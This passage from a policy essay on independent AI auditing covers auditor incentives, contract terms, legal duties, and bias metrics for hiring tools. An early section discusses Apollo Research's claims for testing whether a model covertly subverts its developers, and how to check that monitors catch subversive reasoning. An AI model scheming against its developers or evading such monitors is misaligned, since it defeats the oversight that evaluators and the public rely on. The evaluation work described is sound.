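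This works only if someone passes the findings along. The hospital's auditor can't use a model audit that is kept confidential, and a developer may not want to share a list of its model's weaknesses. Mökander and colleagues set out what to audit, when, and against which criteria, but not who should do the work or how to make sure that anyone acts on it. They also describe how to divide responsibility between a model's maker and the companies that build on it as unresolved, so the three layers are better read as a plan for gathering evidence than as a way to decide who must fix what.

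### Testing the developer's claims

Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or refute them. The developer then has to say something definite, and readers get a verdict on each claim instead of a general impression.

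Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
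- The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

The claims need different evidence. To check the claim about training, an evaluator needs the training data and the records of what was rewarded. One logged attempt would refute the claim that the model never tried subversion internally, but clean logs could not prove it, however many there were. Clean logs are also weak evidence if the developer would have missed an attempt. It therefore makes sense to test the monitors early, for example by planting known examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many they catch.

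A developer that chooses which claims are audited can leave out any it expects to fail. This could happen in the process Tang describes, in which a laboratory publishes a safety case (a structured argument that its system is safe) and invites outsiders to audit the claims in it. Such omissions are harder when the evaluator chooses the claims. Apollo Research, as the evaluator, drew up four claims, and OpenAI accepted much the same list for a four-month pilot, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced.

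An evaluator's list also has gaps, because specialists write about the danger they study. Apollo's claims don't cover discrimination, misinformation, theft of the model or misuse by criminals. They don't cover all subversion either, since the claim about actual attempts concerns the model's use inside the company, not its work for customers. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point, which is fair, but someone reading "all four claims verified" could easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

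Other proposals give evaluators a broader scope. The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes that they cover significant incidents of real-world harm and the company's practices in training, deployment and oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends starting with at least three subjects: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the model is aligned with its developer's intentions. An evaluator can also work without a list of claims. OpenAI's terms for METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities within one training run chosen by OpenAI.

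In a sensible audit, the evaluator would check an agreed set of claims and keep some time for an open search. Deployers and affected people could propose further claims. If the developer declined to make one of them, the report would record the refusal. The developer might have an innocent reason, such as a lack of data, but readers would at least know that the question was open.

### Systems with several suppliers

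Dividing the work between developer and auditor is harder when there are several developers. A hospital may use one company's language model to summarise patient records and feed the summaries into another company's program, which estimates each patient's risk. Each product could pass its own audit while the combination fails, for instance because the summaries omit a detail that the second program relies on.

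The aviation industry has dealt with integration faults for decades. Its auditors check how components work together and test for each fault at the level where it would occur, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. Davis and colleagues open by counting integration failures among the main causes of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

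One review examined how far AI auditing has adopted this approach. A search of six databases in November 2024 returned 4,259 documents, of which 58 dealt with audits that covered more of an AI system than the model. Developers took part in 27 of the audits described and domain experts in 26. Outside suppliers were directly involved in only 15 (25.9%), where they helped with the audit trail but did not lead. Joint audits, in which several parties shared the work, appeared in 65.5% of the documents, with an average of three auditing roles each. Most documents did not identify who led the audit or who answered for the outcome.

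Davis and colleagues also report that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach. This figure may include audits by outsiders, because it almost exactly matches the share of audits left after subtracting those that involved suppliers, and a document can describe an outside audit without mentioning a supplier. The percentages also reflect what has been written about auditing more than how audits are done, since about two-thirds of the documents proposed a method and did not apply an existing one. The search also predates the 2026 agreements between frontier AI companies and evaluators. It is safer to conclude that writers on AI auditing had seldom worked out what suppliers should contribute.

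When the drug company AstraZeneca had an ethics audit of its AI development, some of its training data and models came from outside partners. Davis and colleagues cite the audit's finding that this dependence restricted what both the company and its auditors could examine. AstraZeneca's cooperation could not solve the problem because the company did not have the partners' records.

A supplier can also change or withdraw its component after the audit. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. No test of Claude's answers would have revealed that risk. Before signing a contract, deployers and developers who buy components should get their suppliers to promise cooperation, including notice of updates and answers to an auditor's questions. If a supplier refuses, the auditor can still test the assembled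 system from the outside, and should name the components that nobody could inspect.

### Dividing responsibility for a loan-scoring system

Imagine a software company that sells a loan-scoring system to a bank. The system uses repayment histories from a credit bureau. It also uses another company's language model to sort each applicant's bank transactions into categories such as rent, wages and gambling. The software company hires an external auditor, and the bank agrees to help.

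| Task | Who does it | Who contributes or checks | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose | Developer and bank | Auditor asks whether the statement is precise enough to test | Developer for the product, bank for its use |
| Documenting the system | Developer | Credit bureau and model supplier provide records; auditor confirms the version | Developer |
| Choosing questions | Auditor | Developer, bank and loan applicants suggest problems | Auditor |
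| Building tests | Developer and auditor, separately | Auditor reviews the developer's tests and keeps some of its own secret | Each for its own tests |
| Running tests | Developer during development, auditor before release, bank during use | Auditor checks the developer's settings and full output | Whoever ran the test |
| Interpreting results | Developer and auditor, separately | Lending specialists advise both | Each for its own conclusions |
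| Deciding on release and use | Developer decides to sell, bank decides to use | Auditor presents evidence to both | Developer and bank |
| Making repairs | Developer, with the supplier if its component is at fault | Auditor repeats the test; bank suspends use if necessary | Developer |

Suppose the auditor finds no serious bias in January. In March the model supplier issues an update, and the system begins to classify money sent to relatives abroad as gambling. Immigrants' scores fall, and the bank turns down their applications. The auditor never saw this version. The developer chose the supplier and could have tested the update before using it, and the bank had the figures on who was being refused. The developer and the bank owe the applicants a remedy, and the supplier may share the blame if it had promised to announce changes.

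Now suppose the fault was already there in January and the auditor missed it. If the auditor skipped a promised test or claimed more than the evidence supported, it should answer for that. The developer is still responsible too, because it built and sold the faulty system and it alone could have corrected it or kept it off the market. If a clean report were enough to shift the blame, every developer would have a reason to hire the auditor least likely to find anything. How much compensation each owes will depend on the contract and the country.

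## Keeping the auditor independent: selection, payment and contract

In a second-party audit, the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. This can distort the report even if nobody offers a bribe. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts others. A developer that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for thorough testing, so an auditor can undercut competitors by skipping tests. Deployers that hire the auditor themselves, as employers do under New York City's hiring law, have the same incentives.

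Raji and colleagues collected evidence of the problem from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails them. Selling other services to the same client makes the problem worse. Private testing stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions limits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and many observers think its fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. One study, however, found that the chance to sell other services did not lower the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

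Auditors were also more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that better incentives produce more honest audits comes from a two-year field experiment at factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator.

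Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements.

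The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
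- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings to put different pollutants on one scale, then averaged the results.

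Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, and they falsely reported a plant's reading as compliant 29% of the time. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement does not seem to come from hiring better auditors.

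Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so their owners risked the most from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. In particular, it does not support the common claim that central payment makes auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. A higher fee without checks still allows side payments.

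Gujarat reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The basic conflict of interest is the same for AI, but some AI audits resemble a pollution test much more than others.

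The main result of a bias audit of a hiring tool is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. A second auditor with the same data could recalculate it in an afternoon, and a large gap between the two results would need explaining. A regulator could assign auditors to employers at random, set the fee and order repeat calculations for a sample of the audits.

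Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to check in this way. Two honest evaluators can get different results because one is better at prompting the model, so a discrepancy is weak evidence of dishonesty. An accuracy bonus could even reward the evaluator who finds only what everyone else finds. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with the same certificate, but an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on deceptive models. A regulator or an independent fund could still choose from a short list of specialists, and a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests from its records.

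Someone must also act on the reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but a voluntary AI audit is not backed by a regulator with such powers.

The experiment leaves open who should pay. Raji and colleagues describe the central pool as government funding, but Duflo and colleagues say it consisted of money raised for the study. For AI, a levy on developers is the obvious candidate. Illinois's new AI safety law already includes something like it on a small scale, letting a state agency divide the cost of administering the law among large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A legislature could extend such a fee to pay the auditors.

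### Other ways to protect independence

Governments usually let an organization choose its own private auditor. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems, including those for organic food labels and nursing homes. In all six third-party systems with private auditors, the audited organization chose and paid them. Regulators chose the auditor only where public officials did the audits. Raji and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

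All six of those systems require an official body to accredit auditors. This can keep out incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Accreditation doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient in order to be rehired.

An oversight board goes further because it continues to monitor auditors after approving them. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. One study found that auditors the PCAOB inspected did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Raji's plan for a similar board to oversee algorithm audits. The board would set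 standards and certify auditors, and regulators would arrange data access for those it certified. Raji and colleagues add that the board could discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

The evidence on rotation is mixed. US law requires financial audit firms to change the partner who leads each audit. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. But a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from scratch, which takes a lot of work at a frontier AI company, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators to rotate. GovAI suggests a less demanding alternative, in which auditors who work outside the developer periodically review the findings of colleagues who work inside it.

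An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer later may soften their report. Cooling-off periods address this by making people wait before taking such jobs, and are used in nuclear regulation, bank supervision and financial auditing. GovAI proposes that evaluators wait before joining either the developer they assessed or one of its competitors, but concedes that this could make recruitment harder.

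Disclosing interests is the least demanding safeguard. Before accepting a client and every year afterwards, US audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. GovAI prefers disclosing and managing conflicts of interest to excluding everyone who has one, because few people have the right expertise and many of them have worked for an AI company. This is sensible, but an auditor who discloses that one developer provides most of its income still depends on that developer, and readers can only respond by trusting the report less.

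### Why paying for faults can fail

In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses game theory to argue that trying to prevent leniency by paying auditors for every fault they find would leave nobody willing to audit well.

Bova's model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that wants to reward good auditing but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. Each auditor first chooses whether to be careful or careless. A careful auditor invests in tools and staff, which leaves it one unit worse off than a careless one, and in the main example it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless auditor never catches an unsafe company. The companies see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

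A company that cuts corners gets to market sooner, moving at 1.5 times the normal speed in the main example, but has a 60% risk of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. If an auditor catches the company, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe competitor. In the model, some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are safe only when they face a careful auditor. Bova focuses on the "dilemma zone", where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

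The government can reward auditors in one of two ways. Under what Bova calls Adversarial Incentives, it pays a bounty for each unsafe company the auditor catches. Under Vigilant Incentives, it pays for every company audited and takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives the auditor's net gain per company, calculated with Bova's formulas for a payment of 1.2 units.

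| What the companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Refundable payment, careful auditor | Refundable payment, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the careful auditor loses money in every row. A bounty above about 1.67 units would make careful work profitable in the second row, where there are many unsafe companies to catch. Companies would then notice the careful auditors and start acting safely, so the auditors would have no bounties to collect and would stop investing. Bova finds that spending more on bounties does not solve the problem.

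The refundable payment works in the third row because it rewards the auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. The payment, *g*, has to satisfy

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of careless and careful auditors before any reward, and *p*ₗ is the careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the example this chance is zero and the profits are 0 and −1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

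In the first row, where every company is safe regardless, a careless auditor earns one unit more than a careful one. Auditors therefore start to cut costs, and some companies eventually take advantage, so the problem can return. The refundable payment reduces unsafe behaviour in the model but doesn't end it. If the payment is too high, auditors also slow down companies even where the risks are low and speed would be better for society.

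Much depends on whether the government can find out which auditors missed something. Bova acknowledges that this requires a strong capacity to monitor AI companies independently, and a government with that capacity could do some of the auditing itself. In Gujarat, repeat measurements were a cheap way to do this, but AI has no equivalent yet. The positive effects are also weaker when the model has about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which matters because there are few companies at the frontier. The model's exact numbers are of little use for setting real fees, but the general point still applies to an ordinary contract, which should pay as much for an accurate report on a sound system as for one on a bad system.

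### Voluntary audits and legal duties

A developer that volunteers for an audit can also decide not to have one. In its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes outside assessments that its members use "where appropriate". Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar wording in their own safety policies, and OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible". GovAI warns that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. Laws in the European Union and Illinois limit this freedom to different degrees, but all leave the hiring of the auditor to the company.

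Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes the strongest duty to cooperate, which already applies but only to very large online platforms and search engines. They must give their annual auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral or written questions. They must also "refrain from hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. An auditor who can't get a document can therefore point to a legal duty rather than rely on goodwill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) has more detailed rules, including steps for checking that a platform's preferred auditor meets the law's conditions. A platform that can replace its auditor next year may still influence the report without breaking any of these rules.

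The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers frontier models more directly. It binds only the companies that sign it. They must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", according to the clause that GovAI quoted in September 2026 as a current requirement. The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, which leaves developers and evaluators to settle much of the detail in their contract.

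Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its annual audit requirement starts a year later. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Levi and colleagues. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

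An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had.

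These terms rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor, and the engrossed text has no random assignment, central fund or required rotation. Gujarat's old system required rotation, and false reports were still common. Illinois has one advantage, because the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, which other experts can criticise. It is not yet known whether criticism will matter to an auditor as much as next year's contract, and the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then. A trial would also let an auditor find out which of the developer's restrictions make the work impossible.

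### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Until laws settle these questions, evaluators have to negotiate their own terms. On September 18, 2026, AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that sets out five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies.

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, so they decide what their reports say, and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
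2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company uses several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms of engagement, and companies keep non-disclosure agreements narrow.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on even after a bad report.
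5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition addresses several problems that auditors have had in other industries, particularly the sale of other services. But an evaluator that earns nearly all its income from auditing one developer could still meet the condition, because the audit is not "other" business. The secure funding promised in the fourth condition would help, but the letter does not specify where the money should come from. It could come from a central fund or from long contracts that the developer can't cancel in response to the findings.

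Some signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce, that would get this work, so they would benefit if companies hired more evaluators. But the conditions also restrict evaluators, and the signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The letter gives a standard called AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into set terms. It links to work by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as examples of early adoption, and adds that "far more work will be necessary". With shared terms, each evaluator doesn't have to argue for the same conditions with every company. A contract that relies on AEF-1 should include the full text of the version used and list any departures from it, since readers of the final report can't judge an audit from the name of a standard.

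### Legal safe harbour

Auditors need protection from legal threats as well as from losing work. A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend evaluators or take legal action against them if they act in good faith within agreed rules. Without one, an evaluator may avoid the most revealing tests, because deliberately breaking a system's safeguards can look like an attack.

Outside auditors without a contract face the greatest legal risk. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a demand to stop. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI served subpoenas on civil society groups. Stanford HAI adds that some companies have used anti-hacking laws, which can bring criminal charges.

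GovAI recommends that contracts with evaluators list the protected activities and specify when protection ends. It points to computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to treat good-faith research under their policies as authorised and to promise not to sue. It also cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension. The technical safe harbour matters particularly to uninvited auditors, because a company can stop an outside test by closing the account, without going to court.

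The main objection to protecting auditors from legal action is that someone could steal data or cause damage and then call it research. Protecting only agreed methods reduces this risk, but if the list is too narrow, the auditor can't safely investigate an unexpected finding. The contract should include a quick way to approve new tests. A developer's promise not to sue also binds only the developer, so a prosecutor, or a customer whose data the auditor exposed, could still take legal action. Auditors without a contract need a public policy from the company or, better, protection in law. The Illinois whistleblower rules don't provide this, because they protect certain employees and not outside auditors.

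### A contract checklist

The checklist below draws on proposals from GovAI and the AI Evaluator Forum and on the problems described above. Few auditors will get every term. Those with little bargaining power should insist on editorial control and on a fee that does not depend on the findings, and should disclose in the audit report which other terms the developer refused.

| Contract term | Warning sign it guards against |
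|---|---|
| A regulator or independent fund chooses the auditor, or the contract records how the developer made its choice | The developer turned down several qualified auditors and won't say why |
| The parties fix the fee in advance, and it covers the agreed tests | The price is lower than the cost of doing the work |
| No payment depends on the findings | The last instalment is due only when the developer "accepts" the report |
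| The developer owes the full fee if it ends the audit early | The developer cancels after reading a draft |
| The auditor sells the developer no other significant services | The auditor's proposal comes with an offer of consulting |
| The auditor discloses financial, professional and personal ties, including the share of its income that comes from the developer | One client provides most of the auditor's income |
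| Audit staff wait for an agreed period before working for the developer or a competitor | The lead auditor is discussing a job with the developer |
| The lead auditor changes periodically, or colleagues outside the developer review the findings | The same person has led the audit for years and the reports have become milder |
| The contract lists access rights and a way to request more, with written reasons for any refusal | Requests go unanswered until the audit is nearly over |
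| The auditor keeps editorial control, and the developer may redact only for listed reasons | The developer wants to approve the conclusions |
| The auditor may disclose the terms of the audit and correct false public claims about it | The developer exaggerates the result and the auditor "cannot comment" |
| A safe harbour covers agreed tests, with a quick way to add new ones | The developer's terms of use forbid the tests it has asked for |
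| Confidentiality clauses preserve whistleblowing rights and say what happens if a court demands documents | The non-disclosure agreement has no exceptions |
| The auditor keeps records that allow a second team to repeat a sample of the tests | Nobody else can check the results |

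## Finding qualified auditors and agreeing on criteria

Even with a good contract that protects the auditor from pressure, a developer still has to find a competent auditor and agree with them on what counts as a pass. These problems usually arise together, because the two sides can't tell which skills the audit needs until they agree on the criteria, and auditors with different training will propose different criteria.

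### What auditors say about their own field

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations who did algorithm audits or related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most built their own, and 38% used none of the ready-made auditing tools listed in the survey. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the researchers there were "literally no standards".

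The auditors favored quantitative tests. More than three-quarters checked a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk, 19 called it critical, yet only two auditors linked to documents showing such involvement. Client confidentiality may partly explain why so few did. One internal auditor had watched many workshops with affected people but had never seen the results reach the model, the code or the data.

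Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but they split almost evenly on whether it should define what an audit is. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing company Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous firms, while Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. New York City's hiring law later gave grounds for both concerns.

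For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations and collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting checklists and guidebooks as well as software. The table shows how many tools served each part of an audit. Some tools are counted more than once, and where the paper gives two slightly different totals, the table uses the lower one.

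| Part of the audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring how the system performs | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change afterwards | 13 |
| Getting data or model access through the developer | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

Of the 184 tools for standards, 75 were statements of principle and 41 were checklists or similar self-assessments, and interviewees found many of them too vague to use. One auditor from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" Others wanted guidance on subjects besides fairness, such as privacy. Only six tools helped affected people take part in setting standards, and interviewees warned that consulting people without paying them fairly would exploit them.

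Practitioners also distrusted some of the measuring tools. The most popular one on the software-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Official guidance often recommends SHAP, although Ojewale and colleagues cite critics who think people easily misuse its estimates and doubt that the estimates can show whether a decision was fair.

Both studies mostly reached English-speaking professionals in North America and Europe, partly through the researchers' own contacts. The 2022 survey also came before ChatGPT was released and New York's law took effect, so its percentages may be well out of date. The shortage of standards seems to have persisted. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) still lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles, although it is a literature review and not a new survey of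 auditors.

### Why professions disagree about evidence

An interviewee at a technology start-up told Ojewale and colleagues about a "culture or communications gap" between lawyers and compliance staff on one side and engineers on the other. Such a gap could make it harder for them to agree on, for example, whether it is a problem that a hiring tool ranks women lower than men.

The engineer wants a test that anyone can repeat. If the same applications produce the same gap on the same version of the tool, the engineer accepts the result and looks for the input that causes it. The lawyer asks which rule the gap might break, who has to prove it and what justification the employer could offer. A repeatable gap may be lawful, and an email may matter more in court than the results of many test applications.

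A social scientist is more likely to ask whether the ranking measures anything worth measuring, and who never applied because the advertisement put them off. Answering these questions may require interviews, which an engineer could dismiss as anecdotes. An accountant starts from the employer's own claims and asks for enough reliable evidence to support each one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* borrows this approach. Under the framework, auditors check documents against communication logs, or watch the company's staff redo a calculation. They also decide whether an error is "material", meaning big enough to change a reader's conclusions.

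Each of the four can do careful work that the others find unconvincing. Even statisticians disagree. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), one auditor says that analysts of employment discrimination traditionally choose the group they want to protect before they see the data. New York's rules instead compare every group with whichever one did best, so with a dozen groups, some of them small, one is likely to look disadvantaged by chance alone.

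A mixed team helps only if its members talk to each other. In an example from the assurance framework, the person assessing risks notices that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The person calculating selection rates needs to know this, because the rate that matters is then the share of each group that reaches the first page.

### Who counts as qualified

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with New York's law between July 2023 and January 2024, and found little agreement on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some also advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. They drew their expertise from software engineering, social statistics, human resources and occupational psychology, among other fields. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, an international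 accounting standard for checking non-financial claims. One interviewee rejected the title of auditor, saying that an auditor should not give advice. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit.

According to the assurance framework, auditors in 2024 learned mostly on the job, and few people had discussed what they should know. The framework recommends combining the accounting profession's training in evidence and quality control with technical and ethical knowledge of AI. That is a lot to ask of one person, so it makes more sense to require it of a team.

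Accreditation is one way to identify qualified auditors, but it was among the least popular proposals in the 2022 survey, and 75 respondents put it last. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini still recommend considering it, though they warn that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. Verma and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, member states designate "notified bodies" to check whether certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, meet the Act's requirements. The Act limits the danger of shutting people out because outside investigators don't need that status.

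For now, clients have to judge an auditor's competence directly, and published work is the best evidence. When the survey asked for the best auditors in the field, everyone named by several respondents had published at least one audit. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only four linked to any results. A client can still ask for a redacted report, the names of the people who will do the work, and an example of a fault those people found that a developer had missed.

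### The impact ratio

The most common criterion for hiring tools is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of the men who apply and 36% of the women, the ratio for women is

0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool does not meet the guideline. It would have needed to advance 40% of the women to reach 0.8.

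Women got through at 72% of the rate of men. This ratio doesn't show why, or prove that the employer broke the law, and a ratio above 0.8 wouldn't prove that a tool is fair. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

A gap can also arise by chance. If only 50 men and 50 women applied, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would be a very poor explanation. The ratio also doesn't show how many percentage points separate the groups. Selection rates of 90% and 73% pass with a ratio of 0.81, although they differ by 17 points, while rates of 3% and 2% fail with a ratio of 0.67, although they differ by only one.

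Many tools produce scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, New York's rules define a group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore report a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates for men and women, even if hardly any women reach an interview.

Missing data can undo the calculation completely. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a comfortable ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 45/120 and the ratio to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio rises to 1.08. In general, when *x* applicants have not stated their group, a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, has a true selection rate somewhere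 between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the audits that employers and software vendors had published under New York's law. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes that every unidentified applicant belongs to the same group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

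### New York City's thin standard

Local Law 144 requires little more than this calculation. An auditor has to report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. As Cen and Alur point out, the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

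The law also has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and carry on using the tool. In slides for the audit industry, DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, listed two types of violation, which were failing to meet the requirements for using a tool and failing to give the required notices. A biased result is neither. (It could still help someone sue under other discrimination laws.)

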